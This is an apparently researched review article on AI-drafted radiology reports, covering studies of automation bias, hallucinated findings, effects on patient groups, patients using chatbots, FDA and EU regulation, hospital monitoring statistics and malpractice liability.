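Radiologists reviewing a draft report might catch fabrications more easily than omissions. A radiologist who reads "small right pneumothorax" knows where to look, but nothing in the text points to a fracture that the model left out.

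### Checking drafts with planted errors

A draft report, unlike a score or a bounding box, already contains the sentences the radiologist will sign. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) asked one radiologist and two residents to write reports on 20 chest CT scans. For each scan, the three readers started from either a template describing a normal chest or a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 produced the drafts by adding findings from the original radiologist's report to the template, and in half of the cases the researchers had it insert one to three errors. A more experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

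| | Template | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 29 | 30 |
| Median time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Drafts cut the median time by 24%, although one reader's average time rose. The error figures correspond to about 11 errors with the template and eight with the drafts. If those errors were independent, the true effect of the drafts could be anything from 70% fewer errors to 75% more. The study therefore can't support its conclusion that drafts maintain accuracy.

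The design also favoured the drafts in two ways. Apart from the planted errors, they repeated what a radiologist had already found, which no real model can do. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false. This would make an invented nodule easier to notice than a deleted one, which would leave only an ordinary sentence about normal lungs. The paper does not report how many planted errors remained in the signed reports, or whether readers caught more invented findings than omitted ones, although both could be worked out from its data. Four of its seven authors worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

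AI-generated drafts can change what radiologists write. In a 2025 study in *Radiology*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from AIRead. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* describes one X-ray on which three of the five had noted a nodule before seeing the draft. The draft described scattered calcifications of a kind that old infections often leave. After seeing it, four radiologists included the calcifications and only one kept the nodule. Two radiologists therefore dropped a finding they had already made, which spared the patient needless follow-up if the draft was right but was a mistake if it was wrong.

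Radiologists may also check drafts less carefully as they get used to them. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a related 2025 study with five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, in which the share of drafts they approved without changes rose over time. The researchers suggest that this reflects growing confidence. That is welcome if most of the early edits were unnecessary, but dangerous if the radiologists were checking less. Researchers could test this by inserting drafts with known errors early and late in the sequence and comparing how many the radiologists catch.

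Clinicians can also trust AI too little. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), residents and medical students reported 35 chest X-rays, and the AI alone did better than the readers who had its help. The readers must have rejected some correct suggestions. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical would help them catch wrong drafts, but it would also lead them to reject more correct suggestions.

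### Draft reports in hospital use

The strongest evidence on the benefits comes from Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals in Illinois. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues followed radiologists who used AI-drafted reports in their ordinary work between November 2023 and April 2024. A model built by the hospital system drafted each report within seconds from the new X-ray, one earlier X-ray and the reason for the examination. The radiologist could then choose a template containing the draft and edit it.

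The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using the drafts. Average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, and the plausible saving ranges from 8 to 51 seconds per X-ray. Reporting times did not change among radiologists who had not used the model, so a general speed-up across the hospitals is unlikely to explain the fall.

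The number of words radiologists changed, added or deleted was 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays. They were clearly not signing every draft unread, but a radiologist can edit the style heavily and still miss an error.

Two checks found no loss of quality. Radiologists who did not know which reports had started as drafts reviewed 400 of each kind and rated the two kinds about equally accurate (p = 0.41). Radiologists also issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without.

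Neither check could rule out a moderate increase in serious errors. If 5% of ordinary reports had a serious error, the rate would have to roughly double for a comparison of two groups of 400 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The correction counts are also compatible with anything from half to twice the original rate. More importantly, they include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so they would miss a fabricated finding that the radiologist accepted and no one questioned.

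Radiologists chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for simple X-rays. The researchers acknowledge that a randomized study is still needed.

Savings may be larger for CT, where reports are longer. The Northwestern team's follow-up study of 52,230 CT scans from early 2025 estimated that drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*. The AIRead experiment cut reading time by 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds per X-ray. This was a much larger percentage than in the earlier Northwestern study but half as many seconds, because reporting in the experiment took so little time to begin with.

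The newest results suggest that drafts could reduce errors. In November 2026, the company Aidoc released a preliminary comparison of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays that radiologists had reported with or without First Read, its experimental drafting system. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the rates at which specialists, who did not know which reports had used it, found discrepancies that were likely to matter clinically:

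| | Without First Read | With First Read | Fewer per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 20 |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 15 |

The sample is large enough that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and a reduction of 20 serious discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans would be a major benefit. But Aidoc is evaluating its own product. Unless scans were randomly assigned to be reported with First Read, easier scans or better radiologists could account for part of the gap.

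EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study in which three of five radiologists read chest X-rays 6 to 17 seconds faster with AI and four felt more confident, but accuracy did not improve. This unearned confidence may make radiologists less likely to ask a colleague for a second look.

### Explanations and warnings

Evidence since Jabbour and colleagues' experiment has not been much more encouraging about explanations, which developers often present as a safeguard because they let clinicians see why a model gave its answer. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain MRI scans, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rates the study among the more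 reliable ones it reviews.

An explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of this. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI ratings, and then with heatmaps as well. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which was small enough to be believable. Radiologists often followed the altered ratings.

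Another approach is to tell radiologists when to ignore the AI. At a conference in December 2026, researchers presented a system for mammograms that sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that sensitivity was 95% with this system (93% elsewhere in the article), compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for unaided reading. Specificity did not differ significantly.

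With a warning for uncertain cases, a blank result no longer looks like a negative one. The warning works only if it appears on the cases the system gets wrong. The vision-language models in HalluCXR often gave wrong answers with high stated confidence, so a warning based on that confidence would miss many errors.

### Whether AI help widens gaps between patient groups

If clinicians rely on a model that makes more errors for one group, they will pass some of that difference on to patients. How much depends on how well they catch the errors. In the invented effusion example from the start, the model missed 10% of effusions in group A and 30% in group B. Suppose radiologists confirm 95% of the effusions the model finds. If they also find 71% of those it misses, as radiologists working alone did for the cancers the AI missed in Taib and colleagues' study, they will detect 93% of effusions in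 group A and 88% in group B. If they find only 39%, as the radiologists did when using the AI, they will detect 89% in group A and 78% in group B. Overreliance would then more than double the gap, from 5 to 11 percentage points.

The gap in diagnostic accuracy between patient groups can also grow when the model is equally accurate for everyone. Groh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* by having 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary care doctors 19%, and both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

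Help from an AI system designed to work equally well on all skin tones raised the diagnostic accuracy of both dermatologists and primary care doctors by more than a third. The dermatologists improved about equally on light and dark skin, but the primary care doctors improved more on light skin, which widened the gap in their accuracy between the two. The cause must be how they used the AI's suggestions. They may have been less able to recognize a correct suggestion on dark skin, where many diseases look different from the pictures in textbooks, but the result alone doesn't establish that. Diagnoses for patients with dark skin were still more accurate with AI than without it, which is a reason to improve the help rather than withdraw it.

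A smaller trial found no widening of the accuracy gap between patients. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. After advice from GPT-4, the doctors' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. However, with about 25 doctors in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference in improvement. It also tested treatment decisions, not image reading.

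Testing a model on each patient group is therefore not enough to predict how patients will fare. Researchers also have to test how clinicians perform when using it, and the skin study suggests that results from specialists may not apply to generalists.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients view nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does, and some ask AI models to interpret them, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). Others upload the images, either from a hospital app or as a photograph of a screen. Patients then have to decide whether to believe the model's answer.

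In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten chatbots on low back pain in November 2025. The chatbots included ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. They answered 25 written questions of the kind patients ask, and experts judged 88.4% of their 1,816 recommendations accurate. The researchers then gave the chatbots five deliberately difficult cases with CT or MRI images.

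In three of the cases, the chatbots had to write a report on the images. Their average score was 1.70 on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In the other two cases, the chatbots also received the patient's history and test results, which conflicted with some of what the images showed. Their average score in those cases was 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The chatbots seem to have done better on those two cases because of the text. In one, the notes included a positive test for HLA-B27, a genetic marker linked to ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Most chatbots named the disease but made mistakes about secondary conditions that had to be identified from the images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were basing their diagnoses on the text. Sending the same notes without the images would have tested this directly.

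The answers about images were also less likely to include a warning. Only 28% advised the reader in some form to consult a doctor, compared with 83% of the answers to written questions. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 included no warning in any of their five answers about images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated safety training on text. The requested format may also explain the difference, since three of the five image requests asked for a radiology report, and such reports don't normally tell the reader to see a doctor.

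Five difficult cases are far too few to estimate how often a chatbot would mislead a patient, and newer models may do better. The study still identifies a real risk, because a patient who has received good answers from a chatbot about exercise or painkillers has little reason to suspect that it reads scans poorly.

The danger also depends on whether the error is a false alarm or a missed finding. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that a scan shows a tumour, the patient will probably contact a doctor, who can correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a patient uploads an image of a fractured vertebra but describes what sounds like a strained muscle. If the chatbot relies on the description and misses the fracture, the patient may not seek care, and then nobody will check the answer.

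### Tracing an error to an injury

Kim, Jeong and colleagues, who compared general and medical models in the study described earlier, also surveyed 70 clinicians. About 92% said they had encountered medical hallucinations, and about 85% believed that these could harm patients. The 85% figure records opinions about what could happen, although surveys are sometimes cited as evidence that hallucinations are already harming patients. The survey can't provide a rate of harm, because it counted a clinician who had seen one hallucination in a year the same as one who saw them every day, and people who have noticed problems may be more willing to answer.

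The best-known named incident occurred in a research paper, not in a patient's care. The 2024 paper on Med-Gemini, a medical model from Google, included an example report that described an old stroke in the "basilar ganglia", a structure that does not exist. The model had combined the names of the basal ganglia, which lie deep in the brain, and the basilar artery at its base. Google described the phrase as a common transcription error that the model had learned from its training data. A radiologist would probably have understood what it meant, but the paper's many authors missed the mistake, which shows that people can read a fluent medical sentence several times without noticing an error. It drew wide attention only in 2025, when journalists reported it.

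The Northwestern study describes two cases of delayed care in which people missed a pneumothorax that the AI might have caught. In one case, an emergency department sent a patient home after a preliminary reading overlooked a large pneumothorax, and called the patient back six hours later. In the other, staff noticed the pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level fell, 11 hours after the X-ray. The researchers were testing software that searched the model's drafts for urgent pneumothoraxes but did not yet alert clinicians.

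That software flagged 24 of the 33 urgent pneumothoraxes in 97,651 examinations. For the nine it missed, the model's draft had reported no significant pneumothorax, although radiologists had described eight of them as small, suspected or uncertain. The software also flagged 22 X-rays on which the radiologist reported no pneumothorax. A hospital that used the alerts would need to make sure that nobody was reassured by the absence of one, given what happened when software failed to mark cancers on mammograms.

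None of the studies described here traced an injury to an error in a draft, and none was designed to. Injuries would have been hard to detect even if they were occurring. If three in every 10,000 drafts led to an injury, a rate invented for illustration, the 11,980 reports that Northwestern's radiologists wrote with drafts would have led to about four injuries among thousands of patients who were already ill. To find them, researchers would have to compare each draft with the signed report, identify the errors that the radiologist accepted, and follow those patients through later scans and treatment. Northwestern's system already stores the drafts and final reports, so researchers there could begin with cases in which a later scan contradicted a finding that came from the draft.

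## Approval, monitoring and liability

Northwestern's pneumothorax alerts were simple to score because each one was either right or wrong, but the draft reports that the software searched are much harder to score. Regulators have long experience with software that marks a particular finding, but as of early December 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not appear to have authorized any product that drafts radiology reports.

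### Testing a device that marks one finding

Suppose a company wants to sell software that marks pneumothoraxes. It collects X-rays from several hospitals, and radiologists who haven't seen the software's output decide which show a pneumothorax. The company fixes the threshold in advance, runs the software on every image and counts the hits and false alarms. It may also run a reader study, in which radiologists read the same images with and without the software's marks.

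The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of positive cases. Northwestern's software detected 24 of 33 urgent pneumothoraxes, or 73%, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 56% to 85%. With 330 cases, the uncertainty would shrink to about 5 percentage points either way.

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If the FDA agrees, it *clears* the product. High-risk devices need *approval*, which requires clinical evidence.

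In September 2026, DeepHealth announced that the FDA had cleared its Chest XRay software, which uses a foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers adapt to particular tasks). According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the software detects and locates four categories of abnormality: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the pleural space, and abnormalities of the mediastinum and hila, the central parts of the chest. Because these categories are fixed, a tester can count correct detections and false alarms for each one, so the clearance is a poor guide to how the FDA would treat a foundation model that writes text.

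### Why written reports are harder to test

A report can mention hundreds of findings, but testers can collect enough examples to test only some of them. They may also fail to anticipate important errors. For example, few would have planned a test for invented hysterectomies, which Merlin reported in most abdominal scans.

A large test can also miss rare hallucinations. If a dangerous hallucination appears in none of 1,000 test reports, its true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because a test of that size would miss it about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a hospital system producing 100,000 drafts a year could expect about 300 to contain it.

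A company can make a pneumothorax detector more cautious by moving its threshold. With a model that writes text, the company would have to change the prompt or retrain the model, and either could alter everything else the model writes. Testers also have to run the model several times on each X-ray, because the wording can vary, and someone has to judge whether the errors in each report are significant.

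The model a hospital uses may also differ from the one the company tested, for instance if the product is built on another firm's model and that firm has updated it. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on these problems. Digital Health Insights quotes the paper's warning that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices.

### Designation is not clearance

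Several companies have announced that the FDA gave Breakthrough Device designation to their software that drafts radiology reports. Aidoc received it for First Read in June 2026, according to *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Harrison.ai announced its designation in late November, and a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners also has one.

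The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page describes designation as a way to speed up development and review. A company can apply at any time before it asks for marketing authorization, and must show that the device provides more effective diagnosis or treatment of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. If the device is designated, the company gets more contact with FDA experts and priority review. Designation does not allow the company to sell the device, which must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness.

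By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations and authorized 210 of the designated devices, or 16%. Many of the rest are still in development. The authorized devices include Aidoc's triage software for body CT and Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise, but not either company's drafting software.

That list ends in June and covers only Breakthrough devices. The FDA also keeps a general list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, but warns that it is not comprehensive. Better evidence comes from a Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson, who told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), the company's November announcement, states that its drafting device is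 for investigational use only and has not been cleared or approved.

Harrison.ai also reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and that in an internal test they contained 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. Both figures are promising, but neither measures how often the drafts invent findings or how often radiologists miss something because the draft left it out.

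Although no product is authorized, AI drafts are already used in patient care at Northwestern, which built its own system. Some related software may not need authorization either. An expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* says that software that analyses images directly is still a medical device. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary may now go unregulated in some cases, even when the summary includes a diagnostic recommendation. A language model can also hallucinate when it writes the summary, which is the part of the report that busy doctors are most likely to read.

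### What the FDA is considering

The discussion paper proposes to judge the risk of a generative device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Drafting a report for a radiologist to check would carry less risk than sending the same report straight to a patient. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether patient-facing tools are riskier because patients may be less able to judge an answer, and whether tools for generalists raise a similar concern. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the FDA should not overestimate how well specialists judge answers either.

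The paper proposes testing devices before release in a way modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour and performance in varied settings. Hall Render (2026) adds that the company would set the scoring rules and pass marks beforehand. The company would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, in some cases through a clinical trial. A cheaper option is *shadow deployment*, in which the model drafts reports on real patients but nobody uses them in care. This is particularly useful for report-drafting software because the radiologist writes without seeing the model's draft, so the comparison is free of automation bias.

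The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers.

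Updates are another problem. Companies can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how they will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. These plans work better for changes the company controls than for unexpected updates from the supplier of the underlying model. The FDA is asking how companies should detect such updates, and whether model suppliers might voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models.

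None of this is binding. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the discussion paper is not even draft guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Change control plans are a discouraging precedent, since the FDA proposed them in 2019 and finalized its guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

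MedTech Dive reports that general chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority, so patients who upload their scans to one are using a product the agency has not reviewed for that purpose.

### Rules on differences between patient groups

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that companies report performance for subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. These results can be too imprecise to be useful when a subgroup is small. Suppose a test includes 300 pneumothoraxes, of which 15 are in patients from one ethnic group, and the software finds 12 of the 15. Its measured sensitivity in that group is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. The product could pass comfortably overall while its performance in that group remained uncertain.

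The FDA has also changed how it describes its reviews. When its AI list had 950 devices, the agency said it evaluated "appropriate study diversity", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. A 2025 version of the FDA's page refers to "study appropriateness". The new wording gives companies a weaker public signal about whom to include in studies, though it does not prove that reviewers now ask for less.

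Hospitals have a separate duty under the federal anti-discrimination rule described earlier, which implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, the rule has required them to look for decision tools that could discriminate. This requirement covers tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions but left the provision on decision tools in place.

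The rule clearly covers a model whose prompt states the patient's race. It is less clear whether a hospital has to look into a model that receives only an X-ray, because no input variable records race even though the image can reveal it. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but a hospital that checked its software only for race fields would miss the kind of gap that Yang and colleagues found in CheXzero.

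### Europe and the World Health Organization

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs an assessment by an independent body before it can carry the CE mark and go on sale. The required scrutiny rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The regulation has no separate route for generative models, so report-drafting software must meet the same clinical evidence requirements as other diagnostic software. DeepHealth sells its foundation-model product in Europe under a CE mark, and that version analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

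The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this independent assessment. Developers have to examine their training data for bias, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both backed 2 August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would stop most of these duties from applying directly to medical devices. Its supporters want to spare companies two overlapping sets of rules, but the explicit requirements on bias and oversight could disappear unless lawmakers wrote them into the device rules.

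In January 2024, the World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models, its term for models that accept several kinds of input. It recommends that governments require independent audits once such a model is in wide use, and that the auditors publish results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Such audits would fill a gap left by premarket tests, but the guidance is not binding.

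### What a hospital can monitor

Until regulators settle these questions, hospitals have to do much of the checking. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening".

A hospital that stores both the model's draft and the signed report can count the findings that radiologists add, remove or change. This is more useful than counting edited words, because most edits may concern style, but it can still mislead. Suppose a model invents a finding in 5% of drafts and radiologists remove 80% of the inventions. They correct 4% of reports and sign 1% with an invented finding. If they become less careful and remove only 40%, corrections fall to 2% and the model appears to have improved, but 3% of signed reports now contain an invented finding. To tell whether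 the model has improved or radiologists have become less careful, the hospital needs other radiologists to reread a random sample of images without seeing the draft or the signed report.

Staff can send test requests with no image, a black image or another patient's scan, and check that the system refuses or gives a warning. They should test through the hospital's own software, because mirage rates differed between developers' interfaces and chat apps. If none of 300 such requests produces an invented report, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. A wrong scan of the expected type is the hardest test, and Ahmed and colleagues' trained model failed it more often than any other.

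Before releasing a new version of a model, a hospital can run it on a fixed set of local cases with careful reference readings. Comparing the old and new versions case by case is much more sensitive than comparing their overall error rates. If the old version makes an error in 50 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 70, a difference this large between two separate samples could be due to chance (p = 0.06). But if both versions get 30 of the same cases wrong, the new one has introduced 40 errors and fixed 20, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Running the old version twice would show how many of these changes occur without any update.

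The hospital can do this testing only if it knows about an update, so its contract with the vendor needs to require notice and, ideally, let the hospital keep using the old version until the testing is finished.

### How long a rise in errors can stay hidden

Suppose serious errors in one patient group rise from 2% of signed reports to 4%. The number of reports a hospital has to check before and after the change, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, is

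n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, this is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 reports in each period. The table is for a hypothetical hospital that takes 5,000 chest X-rays a month, 5% of them from patients in the group.

| Rise in error rate | Reports in each period | Wait if experts check all 250 a month | Wait if they check 25 a month |
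|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 15 months | 13 years |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 5 months | 4 years |
| 2% to 6% | 370 | 6 weeks | 15 months |

A hospital that rechecked a random tenth of its reports would therefore need nearly four years to confirm that errors in this group had doubled. It could shorten the wait by rechecking a larger share of this group's reports than of everyone else's.

Omissions take even longer to detect. If the 2% refers to missed effusions, only patients with an effusion count toward the sample. If one in ten patients has an effusion, the hospital would need about 11,400 reports from the group in each period.

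A running score can give an earlier warning. Each checked report with an error adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.69, to the score, and each report without one subtracts ln(0.98/0.96), or 0.02. The score, which never drops below zero, tends to fall while the error rate is 2% and to climb once the rate reaches 4%. With an alarm set at 3.5, the hospital would notice the rise after about 350 reports on average and would have a false alarm about once every 6,000. The hospital needs a reliable figure for the normal error rate, which it may not have for a small group.

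These waits are a serious objection to accepting more uncertainty before release. Monitoring would work reasonably quickly for most patients but very slowly for small groups, whom premarket tests also cover worst. Pooling reports across hospitals would shorten the waits. Twenty hospitals like this one, each checking 25 reports a month, would reach 1,140 in about ten weeks. But the pooled figure could hide a problem at one hospital, such as a different mix of portable X-rays. Developers and regulators are better placed to pool the reports, while each hospital still needs its own checks for large problems.

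### Liability for rejecting the AI's finding

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI finding may be in a worse legal position than one who never used AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on experiments with mock jurors. Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird at Brown University led the main experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in May 2025.

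According to 2 Minute Medicine, 1,334 US adults acting as jurors read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality on a CT scan. The abnormality was either a brain bleed that led to irreversible damage or a lung cancer that led to the patient's death. The radiologist always made the same mistake, but the researchers varied whether AI had found the abnormality and whether the jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

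When the AI had found the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had also missed it. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they knew the AI's error rate. This is reasonable, because most of a model's positive calls can be wrong, as in the invented effusion example, and a juror who knew that would be less surprised that a radiologist had dismissed one.

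A smaller follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people a similar case of a missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who reviewed it twice. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. However, a radiologist who reads every scan both before and after opening the draft may lose much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

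Participants in the experiments read a summary, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Bettelheim also reports that there are few legal precedents. The experiments are better evidence of the direction of jurors' reactions than of how often radiologists would lose in court.

Both studies also concern a radiologist who missed a real finding, so they don't cover one who signs a draft containing an invented pneumothorax, the error that matters most for report-writing models. If radiologists expect more blame for rejecting a true finding than for accepting a false one, they have reason to leave doubtful findings in the report. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. Fear of lawsuits would then add to automation bias, and more fabricated findings would reach patients.

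### Who should be responsible

Doctors' organizations want developers to carry more of the risk. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have made a similar case to the FDA, arguing that the makers of generative devices are best equipped to evaluate them.

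The argument is strong for errors that a clinician could not reasonably detect, such as a higher rate of missed disease in one patient group. A radiologist who sees one patient at a time cannot observe an error rate, but a developer can test for it across thousands of cases. The argument is weaker for an invented fracture that is plainly absent from the image. The radiologist is the last person who can catch that error, and full protection from liability would remove one reason to look. Hospitals also make choices that developers don't control, including which patients to use the software on and whether to test it after an update. A sensible division would make each party responsible for the errors it can find. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an earlier association brief that takes a similar approach, assigning separate duties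 to doctors, developers and healthcare organizations.

The EU has already moved some of the risk to developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. A patient injured by defective software can then claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The patient still has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, although courts can presume either in some cases where the technical evidence is too complex. Stored drafts would be important evidence, because the signed report alone does not show whether the software or the radiologist introduced the error.
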